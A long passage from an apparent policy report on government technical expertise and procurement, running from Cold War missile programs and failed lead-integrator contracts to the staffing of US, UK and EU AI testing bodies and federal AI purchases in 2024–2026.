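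Schriever hired a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, for what the Air Force called systems engineering and technical direction. Its engineers worked out specifications, reviewed designs and made sure parts from different companies would fit together. Air Force officers signed the contracts and kept the final decisions. To limit conflicts of interest, the Air Force barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making hardware for the missiles it supervised.

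The Air Force officers often relied on Ramo-Wooldridge's reasoning as much as they would have on Convair's. But Ramo-Wooldridge did not profit from recommending one missile part over another, so its advice was more likely to match what the government wanted. Hiring Ramo-Wooldridge raised *a*, the chance that official and adviser prefer the same option, more than it raised the Air Force's own E.

Other companies objected that Ramo-Wooldridge could see their designs and plans and use them to compete for other work. These complaints grew in 1958, when Ramo-Wooldridge merged with Thompson Products, a parts manufacturer that had financed it, to form the company later called TRW. After an investigation, a House committee recommended in 1959 that the Air Force get this kind of advice from a nonprofit body. The Air Force sponsored the creation of the Aerospace Corporation in June 1960 to provide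 that advice. Aerospace is now a federally funded research and development center, which makes it a precedent for proposals to use such centers for AI.

The Air Force declared Atlas operational in 1959, five years after Schriever took over, although many early test flights failed. Wernher von Braun's team of government engineers at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama developed a medium-range missile, Jupiter, for the Army at about the same time as the Air Force developed Thor with Ramo-Wooldridge's help. Both missiles worked and performed similarly, so a government could get the necessary expertise either by employing engineers or by hiring independent ones. Two missiles are too few to show which approach was cheaper or more reliable, and both programs had a great deal of money and political support.

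### Handing over the whole system

By the late 1990s the government had cut its acquisition workforce heavily, and some agencies had begun to hire contractors for the work that Rickover's engineers and the Aerospace Corporation had done. These contractors, called lead systems integrators, designed the overall system and chose and managed the other suppliers. Unlike the Aerospace Corporation, they could have a commercial stake in what the government bought.

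In 2002 the Army chose Boeing, working with another contractor, SAIC, to put together Future Combat Systems, a planned family of lightly armored vehicles, drones, robots and sensors connected by a computer network. Army leaders did not think they had the people, skills or flexibility to do it themselves. The estimated cost rose from about $92 billion in 2003 to about $160 billion in 2006. In 2009, after the Army had spent about $18 billion, Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled the vehicles and the Army ended the program. Some of its equipment and software went into later projects.

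The program had problems besides the integrator. The Army had started full development with many technologies unproven, and it wanted vehicles light enough for transport aircraft to carry but able to survive in battle. Gates objected that the vehicles did not reflect what soldiers had learned from roadside bombs in Iraq, and he disliked the contract's fee terms. A skilled Army team might have abandoned the light vehicles sooner, or it might have shared the Army's optimism.

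The Coast Guard, part of the Department of Homeland Security, used the same method for Deepwater, a program to replace its aging ships, aircraft and communications. In 2002 it hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman that could decide what to buy and assign much of the work to its parent companies. The expected cost rose from $17 billion to $24 billion by 2006, partly because the Coast Guard needed more from the program after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

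Its most visible failure was a set of eight patrol boats whose hulls buckled and cracked after the joint venture had them lengthened from 110 to 123 feet. The Coast Guard took all eight out of service in November 2006 after spending almost $100 million. Before construction began on a larger ship, the National Security Cutter, the Coast Guard's own engineers warned that its structure might wear out early. Program managers went ahead anyway, and the Coast Guard later had to strengthen the first two cutters.

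Coast Guard engineers knew what was wrong with the cutter, but under Deepwater they could mostly only advise. Their experience matches a result from Aghion and Tirole's model, in which extra expertise is worth little if the company has the right to decide. In 2007 the Coast Guard announced that it would take back the integrator's role.

Congress responded with a law, enacted in January 2008, that barred the Defense Department from hiring new lead systems integrators for major systems starting in October 2010 and created a fund to recruit and train acquisition staff. In 2010 Congress told the Coast Guard to stop using private integrators too.

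### Satellites with less supervision

The government tried a similar experiment with military satellite programs in the 1990s. Under an approach called total system performance responsibility, it gave a contractor broad goals and made it responsible for how the whole system performed. Officials dropped many detailed standards and reviews, expecting the contractor to work faster and more cheaply without them.

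In 1996 the Air Force hired Lockheed Martin on this basis to build the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of satellites and sensors that detect missile launches. It expected to pay about $4 billion and to launch the first full satellite in 2002. That satellite went up in 2011, nine years late, and the program's cost eventually passed $17 billion, more than four times the original estimate. The satellites now provide missile warning.

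The National Reconnaissance Office, which buys US spy satellites, chose Boeing in 1999 for a program called Future Imagery Architecture, although Boeing had little experience with the kind of optical satellite the program needed. The office canceled the optical part in 2005 after losing at least $4 billion, according to press reports. Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn, but the office seems to have misjudged both which company to hire and how closely to supervise it.

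In 2003 a panel led by Thomas Young, a former president of Martin Marietta, reviewed the government's satellite programs. It found that the government's ability to lead and manage them had seriously eroded, and that officials had put cost ahead of mission success. It also criticized unrealistic budgets and uncontrolled requirements. The Air Force then gave up total system performance responsibility and tried to rebuild its own engineering staff.

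The Aerospace Corporation remained the Air Force's adviser throughout, but independent experts cannot make up for a contract that leaves the important design decisions to the supplier, or for officials who have stopped asking for advice.

### The programs nobody writes about

An auditor can trace a failure through memos, invoices and interviews to find out who knew about the problem and who could have fixed it. That is how we know that the Coast Guard's engineers objected to the cutter before construction. But auditors look for faults, and historians prefer to study programs that changed history or collapsed.

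GAO found that of six less famous projects the cleanup office finished between mid-2021 and mid-2024, five came in early and under budget. Three of those five built storage for treated waste or demolition debris, and such work is much more predictable than turning unfamiliar waste into glass. The department's buyers look better on these projects than at Hanford, although they worked for the same office under the same high-risk designation.

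A study of *Nautilus* alone might give too much credit to Rickover's two job titles, because a similar arrangement failed to produce a nuclear-powered bomber. While Rickover was building submarines, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission ran a joint bomber program, and one general held posts in both organizations. President Kennedy canceled the program in 1961, after about 15 years and $1 billion, without a nuclear-powered flight. An aircraft reactor was a harder problem than a submarine reactor, though, because the shielding that protects the crew is very heavy.

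An agency is most likely to hand over a whole system when the system is too complicated for its own staff, so lead systems integrators got some of the hardest programs. Some of those would have failed under any management. The Coast Guard still had trouble after it took control back from its integrator. The estimated cost of its Offshore Patrol Cutter program rose from $12.5 billion in 2012 to $17.6 billion in 2022, and the Coast Guard allowed construction to begin before the design was stable.

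The cases are most persuasive where they show how missing knowledge, or knowledge without authority, led to a bad decision. The earthquake study at Hanford and the warnings about the cutter both do this. The overall cost of Future Combat Systems does not, because the Army's ambitions alone could have produced it, regardless of Boeing's role. The histories also cannot show how much a good team would have saved, because nobody built the same system twice with different buyers.

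### The defense workforce after the cuts

The Defense Department cut its acquisition workforce roughly in half during the 1990s. With money from a fund that Congress created in 2008, it rebuilt part of what it had lost, growing the workforce from about 126,000 people in 2008 to about 165,000 in 2017. The workforce includes contract specialists, auditors and logistics staff, and most of its members are not engineers, so its size is a poor measure of how many could challenge a supplier's technical claims.

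In 2025 the Defense Department began shrinking its civilian staff again through resignation offers and a hiring freeze. The head of the Space Force, which buys most military satellites, told senators in May that it expected to lose almost 14 percent of its civilian employees. The same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that independently oversees the testing of new weapons to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using support contractors. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. Its staff judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions and do not report to the officials buying them, so the cut left the department with fewer people to evaluate its purchases independently.

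In November 2025 Hegseth announced changes to how the department buys weapons. Senior officials would each control a portfolio of related programs, have more freedom to move money between them and stay in their jobs longer. The department would favor commercial products and try to keep at least two suppliers competing well into a program. The services began appointing these officials over the following months. Longer tenure and a second supplier address weaknesses that the older programs exposed. But an official with more authority and fewer engineers may also approve a bad idea more quickly.

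The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the Energy Department's nuclear weapons program for the military, planned to expand its federal workforce but lost staff instead. Congress had removed a legal limit on the number of federal employees at the agency, and in 2024 it began hiring to handle its largest workload since the Cold War. Early in fiscal year 2025 it had 1,991 federal employees. By March 2026 it had lost 236, or 11.9 percent, including nuclear engineers and contract specialists, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*. The agency had also stopped its workforce planning in response to presidential directives. The remaining 1,755 employees oversee about 70,000 contractor employees and a $200 billion program to modernize nuclear weapons and the plants that make them.

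## How much AI expertise governments held from 2024 to 2026

The US government has not published how many of its staff could judge a frontier AI developer's work, although the National Nuclear Security Administration knows how many nuclear engineers it has lost. The nearest figures come from hiring drives, agency websites, budgets and press reports, and they often lump together people with very different skills.

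### Who counts as an AI expert

Suppose the company in the power-grid project reports a high score for its model. A researcher who has trained or tested large models can check the score and, if necessary, build a new test. A data scientist who normally predicts tax fraud could analyze the new test's results but has probably never designed such a test. A technology manager would know how to install the model on the agency's network, and a policy specialist would know which rules apply to it. The official needs all of these people, but probably only the researcher can judge the company's estimate of how long retraining would take.

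Official counts mix these groups because governments wanted AI staff for many purposes. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a hiring drive for "AI and AI-enabling talent". According to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026), the drive covered people who could develop, manage and monitor AI systems, as well as people who could train other federal employees or study AI's effects on society, including legal effects. The hiring total therefore counted lawyers and machine-learning engineers alike. The broad scope made sense at the time because most agencies wanted to use AI and had no plans to check how a company had trained it.

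Personnel records sort people by occupation, such as computer science or information technology management, so they don't show whether someone has ever worked on a large model. In 2023 GAO found that the Defense Department had not defined its AI workforce and so could not identify who was in it.

### Hiring and firing in Washington

In July 2024 the White House reported that agencies had hired more than 200 people through the hiring drive. A government task force had projected that April that the total would reach 750 by September 2025. In federal job listings examined by Brookings, the number of technical jobs that called for AI skills rose from none in 2016 to 318 in 2024, about 9 percent of all technical jobs. Many of those jobs probably involved using or managing AI tools, so the count is a poor guide to how many people could test a frontier model.

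Many of the hiring drive's recruits were still on probation when the Trump administration began mass firings in February 2025. Probation lasts a year or more for new federal employees, and agencies can dismiss them easily during that time. Firings and resignations shrank the federal workforce by about 250,000. Brookings does not estimate how many of those who left were AI specialists, so the government could have lost anywhere from a modest part of the AI specialists it gained in 2024 to most of them.

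The government also lost people who knew how to buy software. The General Services Administration closed 18F, a small team of technologists who helped other agencies build and buy digital services. The White House turned a similar team, the US Digital Service, into the base for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk led for its first four months. Few of these technologists had trained large AI models, but they could write sensible requirements and question a contractor's estimates, the buying skills that Kelman considered most important.

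Treasury lost 33,000 employees between January 2025 and November 2026, including nearly 2,200 in IT management, according to FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (2026). The department is recruiting IT staff again. The IT management loss is much larger than any count of AI specialists in this period, but most of these employees ran networks, databases and help desks.

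Some of the most relevant expertise was lost among people who would not be counted as AI staff. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes biologists as well as AI researchers. By the end of Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, three former officials told The Washington Post in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The team coordinated the agencies that deal with biological hazards and gave top officials scientific guidance. Cuts early in Trump's second term depleted it, and by August 2026 the White House was trying to strengthen its defenses against biological attacks, partly because officials feared what AI could do.

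Outsiders feared similar damage at the Commerce Department, whose National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the government's main AI testing center. When reports of cuts at NIST appeared in February 2025, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2025) that the cuts would deprive the country of its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. The testing center survived, but after another round of firings at Commerce that October, an industry source told Axios' *Scoop* (2025) of a belief that the department would replace lost technical staff with contractors rather than rebuild its own capacity. This is one anonymous source's account of what people expected, but it closely resembles the decline of government laboratories that the Bell Report described in 1962.

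### The US Tech Force

In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, announced the US Tech Force, a program to hire cohorts of 1,000 fellows for technical jobs lasting one or two years. Most large agencies would get teams of about 30 to 40 people, and managers would come from the private sector. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, according to Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. By November 2026 Treasury was relying heavily on the program, the official in charge of its shared services told a conference.

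A team of 30 to 40 people may be as large as the whole federal AI testing center. But the program mostly recruits people early in their careers, and agencies want them mainly to modernize systems and put AI to use. A good software engineer can learn to test models, though perhaps not quickly enough to be useful before a two-year term ends. Brookings also warns that federal employees who dislike a change can wait for the fellows to leave.

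Salvador and colleagues are more enthusiastic about the Tech Force and want Congress to help pay for it. They work for the America First Policy Institute, a close ally of the Trump administration, but they describe the government as "dangerously behind on AI" and structurally unable to meet its needs. The complaint that the government lacks expertise therefore comes from allies of the administration as well as its opponents.

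### Chief AI officers and the companies that hire officials

In 2024 the Biden administration told each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, and many agencies gave the title to an executive who already ran their data or IT. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 people who had left the job and found that the role mostly reinforced their existing careers. This suggests that the title did not create many new AI specialists, although a person's next job is only an indirect sign of what they know. A chief AI officer can be good at the job without being able to evaluate a frontier model, because the job is mainly to manage how an agency uses AI.

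The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, has counted more than 100 former senior officials from the Biden administration who moved to companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. This is compatible with the Brookings finding, because the Brookings study covers people who held one particular post, while the Project looked for senior officials of any kind who had joined these companies. Many senior officials are lawyers, policy advisers or managers, so the count is probably better evidence that the companies gained knowledge of government than that the government lost AI researchers. Former officials still help a company in negotiations, because they know what their old agencies can and cannot check.

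### The federal testing center

The US government's main frontier AI testing body opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its staff include AI researchers, software engineers, measurement scientists and specialists in cybersecurity and biological security. Of the federal civilian bodies in this period, CAISSI most clearly employed people who could test large models.

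NIST does not publish CAISI's headcount, but a few dozen is a reasonable guess. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had more than three times as many staff. If UK AISI had between 100 and 200 people in all, CAISI had fewer than about 33 to 67. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million and the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. That funding could have paid for about 43 such employees if CAISI had spent nothing on computing or outside contracts. CAISI could have had more staff if some earned less or if other agencies lent it people.

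Those few dozen people work in six teams, so an average team may have about seven members. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists teams for cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the security of AI agents, the general abilities of new models, AI in everyday use, and partnerships with companies. None of the teams was hiring on September 30, 2026. The cyber team would be the natural one to help with the power-grid project, but it would also have to keep testing every important new model's ability to attack computer systems.

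Estimates of CAISI's budget differ because some leave out a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and a government technology fund lent another $10 million, spread over 2025 and 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, counts only the appropriation and puts the British institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's. Transformer includes the loan, which lowers the ratio to almost six.

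For fiscal 2027, the administration asked Congress for $27 million for CAISSI, with $11 million as its base and $16 million for more testing. That would be 80 percent more than CAISSI had in 2026. The loan covers only 2025 and 2026, so if Congress approved only the base, CAISSI would have less to spend than before. In early November, a month into the new fiscal year, the Associated Press still put CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year.

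### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had recently worked at Anthropic, to direct the center. The White House removed Burns four days later. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over the military's use of its models, and many people blamed the removal on the administration's hostility to the company. Commerce replaced Burns with Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, and praised Fall's "scientific leadership" in a statement to The Daily Signal (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

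Fall left after three months. Commerce confirmed the resignation to Axios on July 20 (*Scoop*, 2026), and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the center's acting director while still running NIST. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary to ask why the center had no permanent leader. Khanna (2026) cited public reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall, although Commerce had called Fall's departure a resignation. The center still had no permanent director in November.

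Burns's removal shows a hiring problem that NASA did not have with engineers from aircraft companies. Only a few companies train frontier models, so most people with recent experience training them have worked for one of those companies. If the government quarrels with a company and then distrusts its former employees, it rules out many of the few people it could hire. A former employee may still own shares in the company, which is a conflict of interest, but an agency can deal with that by requiring the person to sell them.

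The White House also took more direct control of CAISSI's staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on October 12 that three unnamed senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, according to the same report, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the center. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

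Some people think this could bring the center more money and attention, while critics worry that the White House will alter or suppress its findings. Both could happen. If CAISI has only a few dozen employees, losing three senior ones would also leave fewer experienced people to supervise testing.

The center kept some of its expertise after its directors left. In July Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), was still the center's head of AI safety, and two people familiar with the center told Transformer that its testing and research were continuing. The Associated Press reported in November that other staff had left, without giving a number. No law establishes the center, as Salvador and colleagues point out, so each administration can change the center's leaders, tasks and name without asking Congress.

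### Secret agencies, the Pentagon and the laboratories

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, may have more people who understand frontier models than CAISI does. It has long employed large numbers of mathematicians and computer scientists, and it opened an AI Security Center in 2023, but it keeps its staffing secret. In April 2026 it was using Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, according to an Axios report cited by The Daily Signal. NSA staff could learn a lot about what the model does by using it, but much less about how Anthropic trained it or how hard it would be to change.

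The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, founded in 2022, helps the armed forces use data and AI. It employs software engineers and data specialists alongside managers and buyers, so even an exact headcount would not show how many could test a frontier model. The office had three permanent chiefs between 2022 and 2025. In August 2025, after several senior staff left, the Pentagon placed the office under its head of research and engineering.

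The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories have some of the world's fastest computers and people who know how to run very large calculations on them, which most agencies lack. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory have worked on training language models for science. But contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories, so most of the scientists are not federal employees. They could advise an official much as the Aerospace Corporation advised the Air Force, because the laboratories do not sell a frontier model. However, some laboratories work with AI companies on supercomputing, so their advice would not be completely independent.

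The total number of experts at these bodies overstates the expertise any one official could use. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns the center to lead unclassified tests and coordinate with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. An official at one department who is negotiating with an AI company may never hear what a specialist at another has learned, especially if it is classified. Vann found the same problem between offices of a single agency, where sharing knowledge required no security clearance.

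### Britain, the European Union and Asia

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, with experience in industry, universities and nonprofit laboratories. It lists policy, operations and strategy staff separately, so its count is the most useful that any government publishes. But "technical" covers software engineers and specialists in subjects such as cybersecurity, as well as people who have trained large models.

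The British institute's leadership has also changed. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. But the senior researchers under him have long experience in AI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

The European Union's AI Office has more staff than UK AISI but a much broader job. It had more than 125 employees in August 2026, according to veda.ng, a personal website that compiles public figures on government AI bodies. Only one of its six units is devoted to AI safety, and its staff include lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants. The AI Office could therefore have fewer people able to test a frontier model than UK AISI.

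Figures for other countries are less reliable, and most also come from veda.ng. Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024 within a government IT agency, has about 23 staff, a number the government has said it will double. Singapore spends about S$10 million a year on an institute at Nanyang Technological University, which means that much of its expertise is in a university. Canada promised C$50 million in 2024 but has published no clear record of how much it has spent.

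China has no close equivalent to UK AISI. In 2025 a group of universities, state research institutes and other bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in international discussions on AI safety. Its members employ many capable AI researchers, but the association doesn't publish how many of them advise the government or can test companies' models.

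A country's total AI budget is also a poor guide to the size of its AI safety institute. South Korea set aside 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, but that money is for industrial policy. In October 2024 the think tank CSIS put the annual budgets of most AI safety institutes at around $10 million. CAISI's appropriation is therefore ordinary by international standards, but most of the other institutes are in countries without a frontier AI company.

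### Beside the developers

AI companies do not publish comparable counts of their technical staff either. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that the company had grown from just over 1,000 employees to more than 3,000 in a year. That total includes sales, legal and administrative staff. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, a family of models released that year, names more than 3,000 contributors. That count is closer to a technical headcount, though some contributors probably spent only part of their time on the project.

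| Body | People | Annual funding | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | A few dozen, estimated | About $15 million, including a loan | Fiscal 2026 |
| UK AISI | 100+ technical staff | £66 million | 2026 |
| EU AI Office | 125+ staff of all kinds | No comparable figure | August 2026 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | About 23 staff | No comparable figure | August 2026 |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | No comparable figure | About S$10 million | August 2026 |
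| OpenAI | 3,000+ staff of all kinds | | Mid-2025 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 3,000+ named contributors | | 2025 |

The Gemini report names about 30 people for every technical employee at UK AISI, which also has to follow OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. If CAISI has 40 employees, the report names about 75 people for each of them. The Shuttle program had about 9 contractor employees per civil servant in 2002, and Hanford now has about 60 workers per federal employee.

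These ratios exaggerate the gap in one way. NASA's civil servants had to follow thousands of separate tasks on the Shuttle, whereas a testing team can learn a good deal from the finished model without following everyone who built it. A few dozen people might be enough to test one model for one danger, but they would be far too few to check a developer's choices of data and training methods throughout a project, as Rickover's engineers did with reactors.

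### What headcounts leave out

A headcount gives a new graduate and Geoffrey Irving equal weight. Someone who has led research at a frontier developer knows which results are suspicious and which questions the company would rather not answer, and a good junior team may take years to learn this. But a small body that depends on a few such people is fragile. If one or two of them leave CAISI, it could lose much of what it knows about training models while its headcount hardly changes.

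Experts also need access to the models. IFP reported that weeks after Anthropic released Mythos to selected users in 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend power grids and other essential services, still did not have it. Without access, the agency could not have tested the model, however many security specialists it employed. UK AISI gets access to leading models before release through agreements with the companies, and CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements, so both have to stay on reasonable terms with the developers they examine.

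Computing power affects which questions a team can answer. UK AISI has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, though it shares them with other researchers. With enough computing time, its staff could run small training experiments and use the results to judge a company's claims about how hard a change would be. CAISI must pay for both staff and computing out of about $15 million, so it would probably have to borrow a national laboratory's machines for any sizeable experiment.

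Expertise also has to reach someone who can act on it. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer describes CAISI as having some of the best technical talent in Washington but little influence, because neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, both institutes raise the chance that the government is informed, but neither has the right to decide. The EU AI Office, by contrast, has had legal authority since August 2, 2026 to demand technical documents from developers, order changes, restrict a model's release and impose fines. In mid-August it was still recruiting about 40 people to help with enforcement.

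## What happens when agencies specify and buy AI

Federal officials who buy AI say they lack people who understand it. The most thorough study of their purchases is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). GAO examined 13 purchases at the Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) departments and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government. Its auditors read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials in charge, as well as officials at the Commerce Department, mainly about NIST's work for other agencies.

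### Thirteen purchases

GAO took the problems that most of the five agencies had raised, sorted them into six groups, and then confirmed that all five had them.

| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding technical experts | VA officials struggled to write criteria for choosing a supplier |
| Securing rights to data and intellectual property | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share a model's damage estimates with the states |
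| Slow purchasing procedures | VA leaders said some contracts take two years to award |
| Defining requirements and contract terms | An early military program could not hold suppliers to weekly deadlines |
| Testing before and after purchase | NIST officials said that no well-defined, universal tests exist |
| Predicting prices and total cost | One company wanted about $300,000 per Army vehicle per year for software |

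The VA case involved software that helps staff assess veterans' benefit claims. Officials told GAO that they had too little technical expertise to set effective criteria for comparing companies' offers. An agency has to judge offers by the criteria it has published, so experts who arrive later cannot easily fix bad criteria. An official without technical help might give points for years of experience with AI, while an expert might have each company process old claims whose correct outcome the department already knows. GAO does not report whether the department chose the wrong company, so the case does not show how much harm resulted.

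FEMA used an existing contract to buy a tool that drafts plans for reducing damage from natural disasters, because awarding a new contract would have taken too long. The existing contract limited the terms officials could add, so they could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award, although they wanted to.

Agencies sometimes write vague contracts because they are in a hurry, not because they lack expertise. The Defense Department wanted quick results from Maven, a program that finds potential targets in images, so it first funded the program without well-defined requirements. Maven's managers later found that they could not hold suppliers to weekly deliverables. They now write performance measures into follow-on contracts and have given several companies small contracts to test their products before making larger purchases.

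Officials sometimes judged a purchase well. The Army rejected the vehicle software, which would have cost more than $500 million a year in license fees alone. VA dropped a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicide risk, because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. But VA officials kept no record of what they had learned, while the department was making several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. FEMA officials noticed that a damage-assessment model had trouble telling different types of dwellings apart. They told the supplier but did not document the problem, and FEMA kept using the supplier for another year. None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO studied required staff to record such lessons, though all four agreed to start requiring it.

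The study identifies problems better than it measures them. GAO did not choose the 13 purchases to represent all federal AI buying, and officials may be more willing to blame a shortage of experts than their own decisions. The unanimity on the six challenges is also less striking because GAO went back to the agencies to confirm the list. Only four of the purchases used generative AI, the kind that frontier developers sell, and all 44 contracts predate the government's largest agreements with those developers.

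### What the Pentagon asked for

In mid-2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The office's announcement (CDAO 2025) describes a "commercial-first approach" that would draw on the companies' technology and staff.

HigherGov, a database of government contracts, reproduces the one-sentence public description of OpenAI's task, which was to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities to address critical national security challenges" in combat and in office work. The notices for Anthropic's and Google's agreements use almost the same words. An official told Breaking Defense (2025) that OpenAI would build AI agents to complete mundane tasks. The public description is too broad for anyone to use it to reject a bad prototype.

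The Pentagon had some reason to be vague, because a prototype is a way to find out what is useful. It used a type of agreement exempt from most federal purchasing rules, which GAO considers more flexible but riskier for accountability. It also committed little money at first, setting aside $1,999,998 for OpenAI at signing, or 1 percent of the ceiling. By the end of March 2026, the public record showed one dollar more and an end date a year later, though the Pentagon may have recorded other payments elsewhere.

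The four companies were also helping the Pentagon decide what it needed. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of the agreements, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. All four companies agreed to give the Pentagon feedback on its AI strategy, train its staff and forecast the risks of coming models. Anthropic also planned to identify where AI could help the Pentagon most and then build prototypes, according to Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*.

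This could make the Pentagon a better customer, since few people outside these companies know as much about frontier models. But the four companies sell the technology they advise the Pentagon on, whereas the Air Force barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making hardware for the missiles it supervised. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest.

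The agreements also allowed the Pentagon to give the companies test data for military uses. The data would help the companies build relevant systems, but the Pentagon would then need separate data to test them. Under White House guidance on buying AI, which GAO summarizes, agencies should run independent evaluations on data that the supplier cannot see.

A document released in the lawsuit calls for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they should rarely turn down a military request. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI said the document was the Pentagon's draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon says the phrase is in none of its active contracts with OpenAI.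 If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon asked for a change to the product, the company refused, and the two sides still signed a contract.

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks and to place its own engineers with military units. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes wording that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also involved limits of this kind. Customers normally write the requirements for a product, but here the supplier also obtained limits on how the customer could use it.

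The Pentagon signed classified-network agreements with seven companies in May, DW reported, and SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that it was unclear which products they covered. Later versions of the 2025 agreements list additional deliverables, but the government has redacted the descriptions, so the Pentagon may have specified more than the public can see.

### A dollar per agency

GSA's deals leave less doubt, because they are for products that already existed. Under its OneGov program, GSA negotiates one price for the whole government. GSA (2025) announced in August that any federal agency could have Anthropic's Claude for up to a year for $1. OpenAI also charged $1 per agency, and Google charged 47 cents, as Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

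The Anthropic deal offered two standard versions of Claude, updates as new features came out, and technical help with using them. GSA's announcement covers price, security and support, but includes no accuracy target or request to change the model. These terms are reasonable for drafting memos, because an agency that dislikes the results can stop using the product after spending a dollar and some staff time.

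Dropping a product gets harder as people come to depend on it. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to AI tools, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, had warned that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." By then agencies would have built their work around the tools, and few of the renewal terms were public.

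The renewals were better than this warning might suggest. Under the new OpenAI deal, which GSA expected to take effect on October 1, agencies pay half the normal price for what they use for 27 months, with no minimum order. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to a 40 percent discount, also with no minimum. Agencies can still leave and have several suppliers to choose from. But half price can cost a busy agency far more than a dollar, and without a minimum order, the developer has no guaranteed income to lose if it refuses a request.

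GSA tried to set common terms for AI purchases by drafting a contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a revised version in August. They disliked its "unbiased AI principles" and the possibility that it would exclude open-source AI (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the clause about six weeks later. Some commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). GSA can therefore impose conditions on companies that want federal business, but conditions that apply to every supplier are far less detailed than a specification for a particular model.

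### Purchases in other countries

Other governments seem to be buying AI in much the same way. The Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that works on public procurement, spoke to more than 50 practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Its paper *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* reports that public bodies mostly buy off-the-shelf licenses for low-risk jobs such as drafting and managing documents. Central technology agencies increasingly negotiate for all departments, as GSA does.

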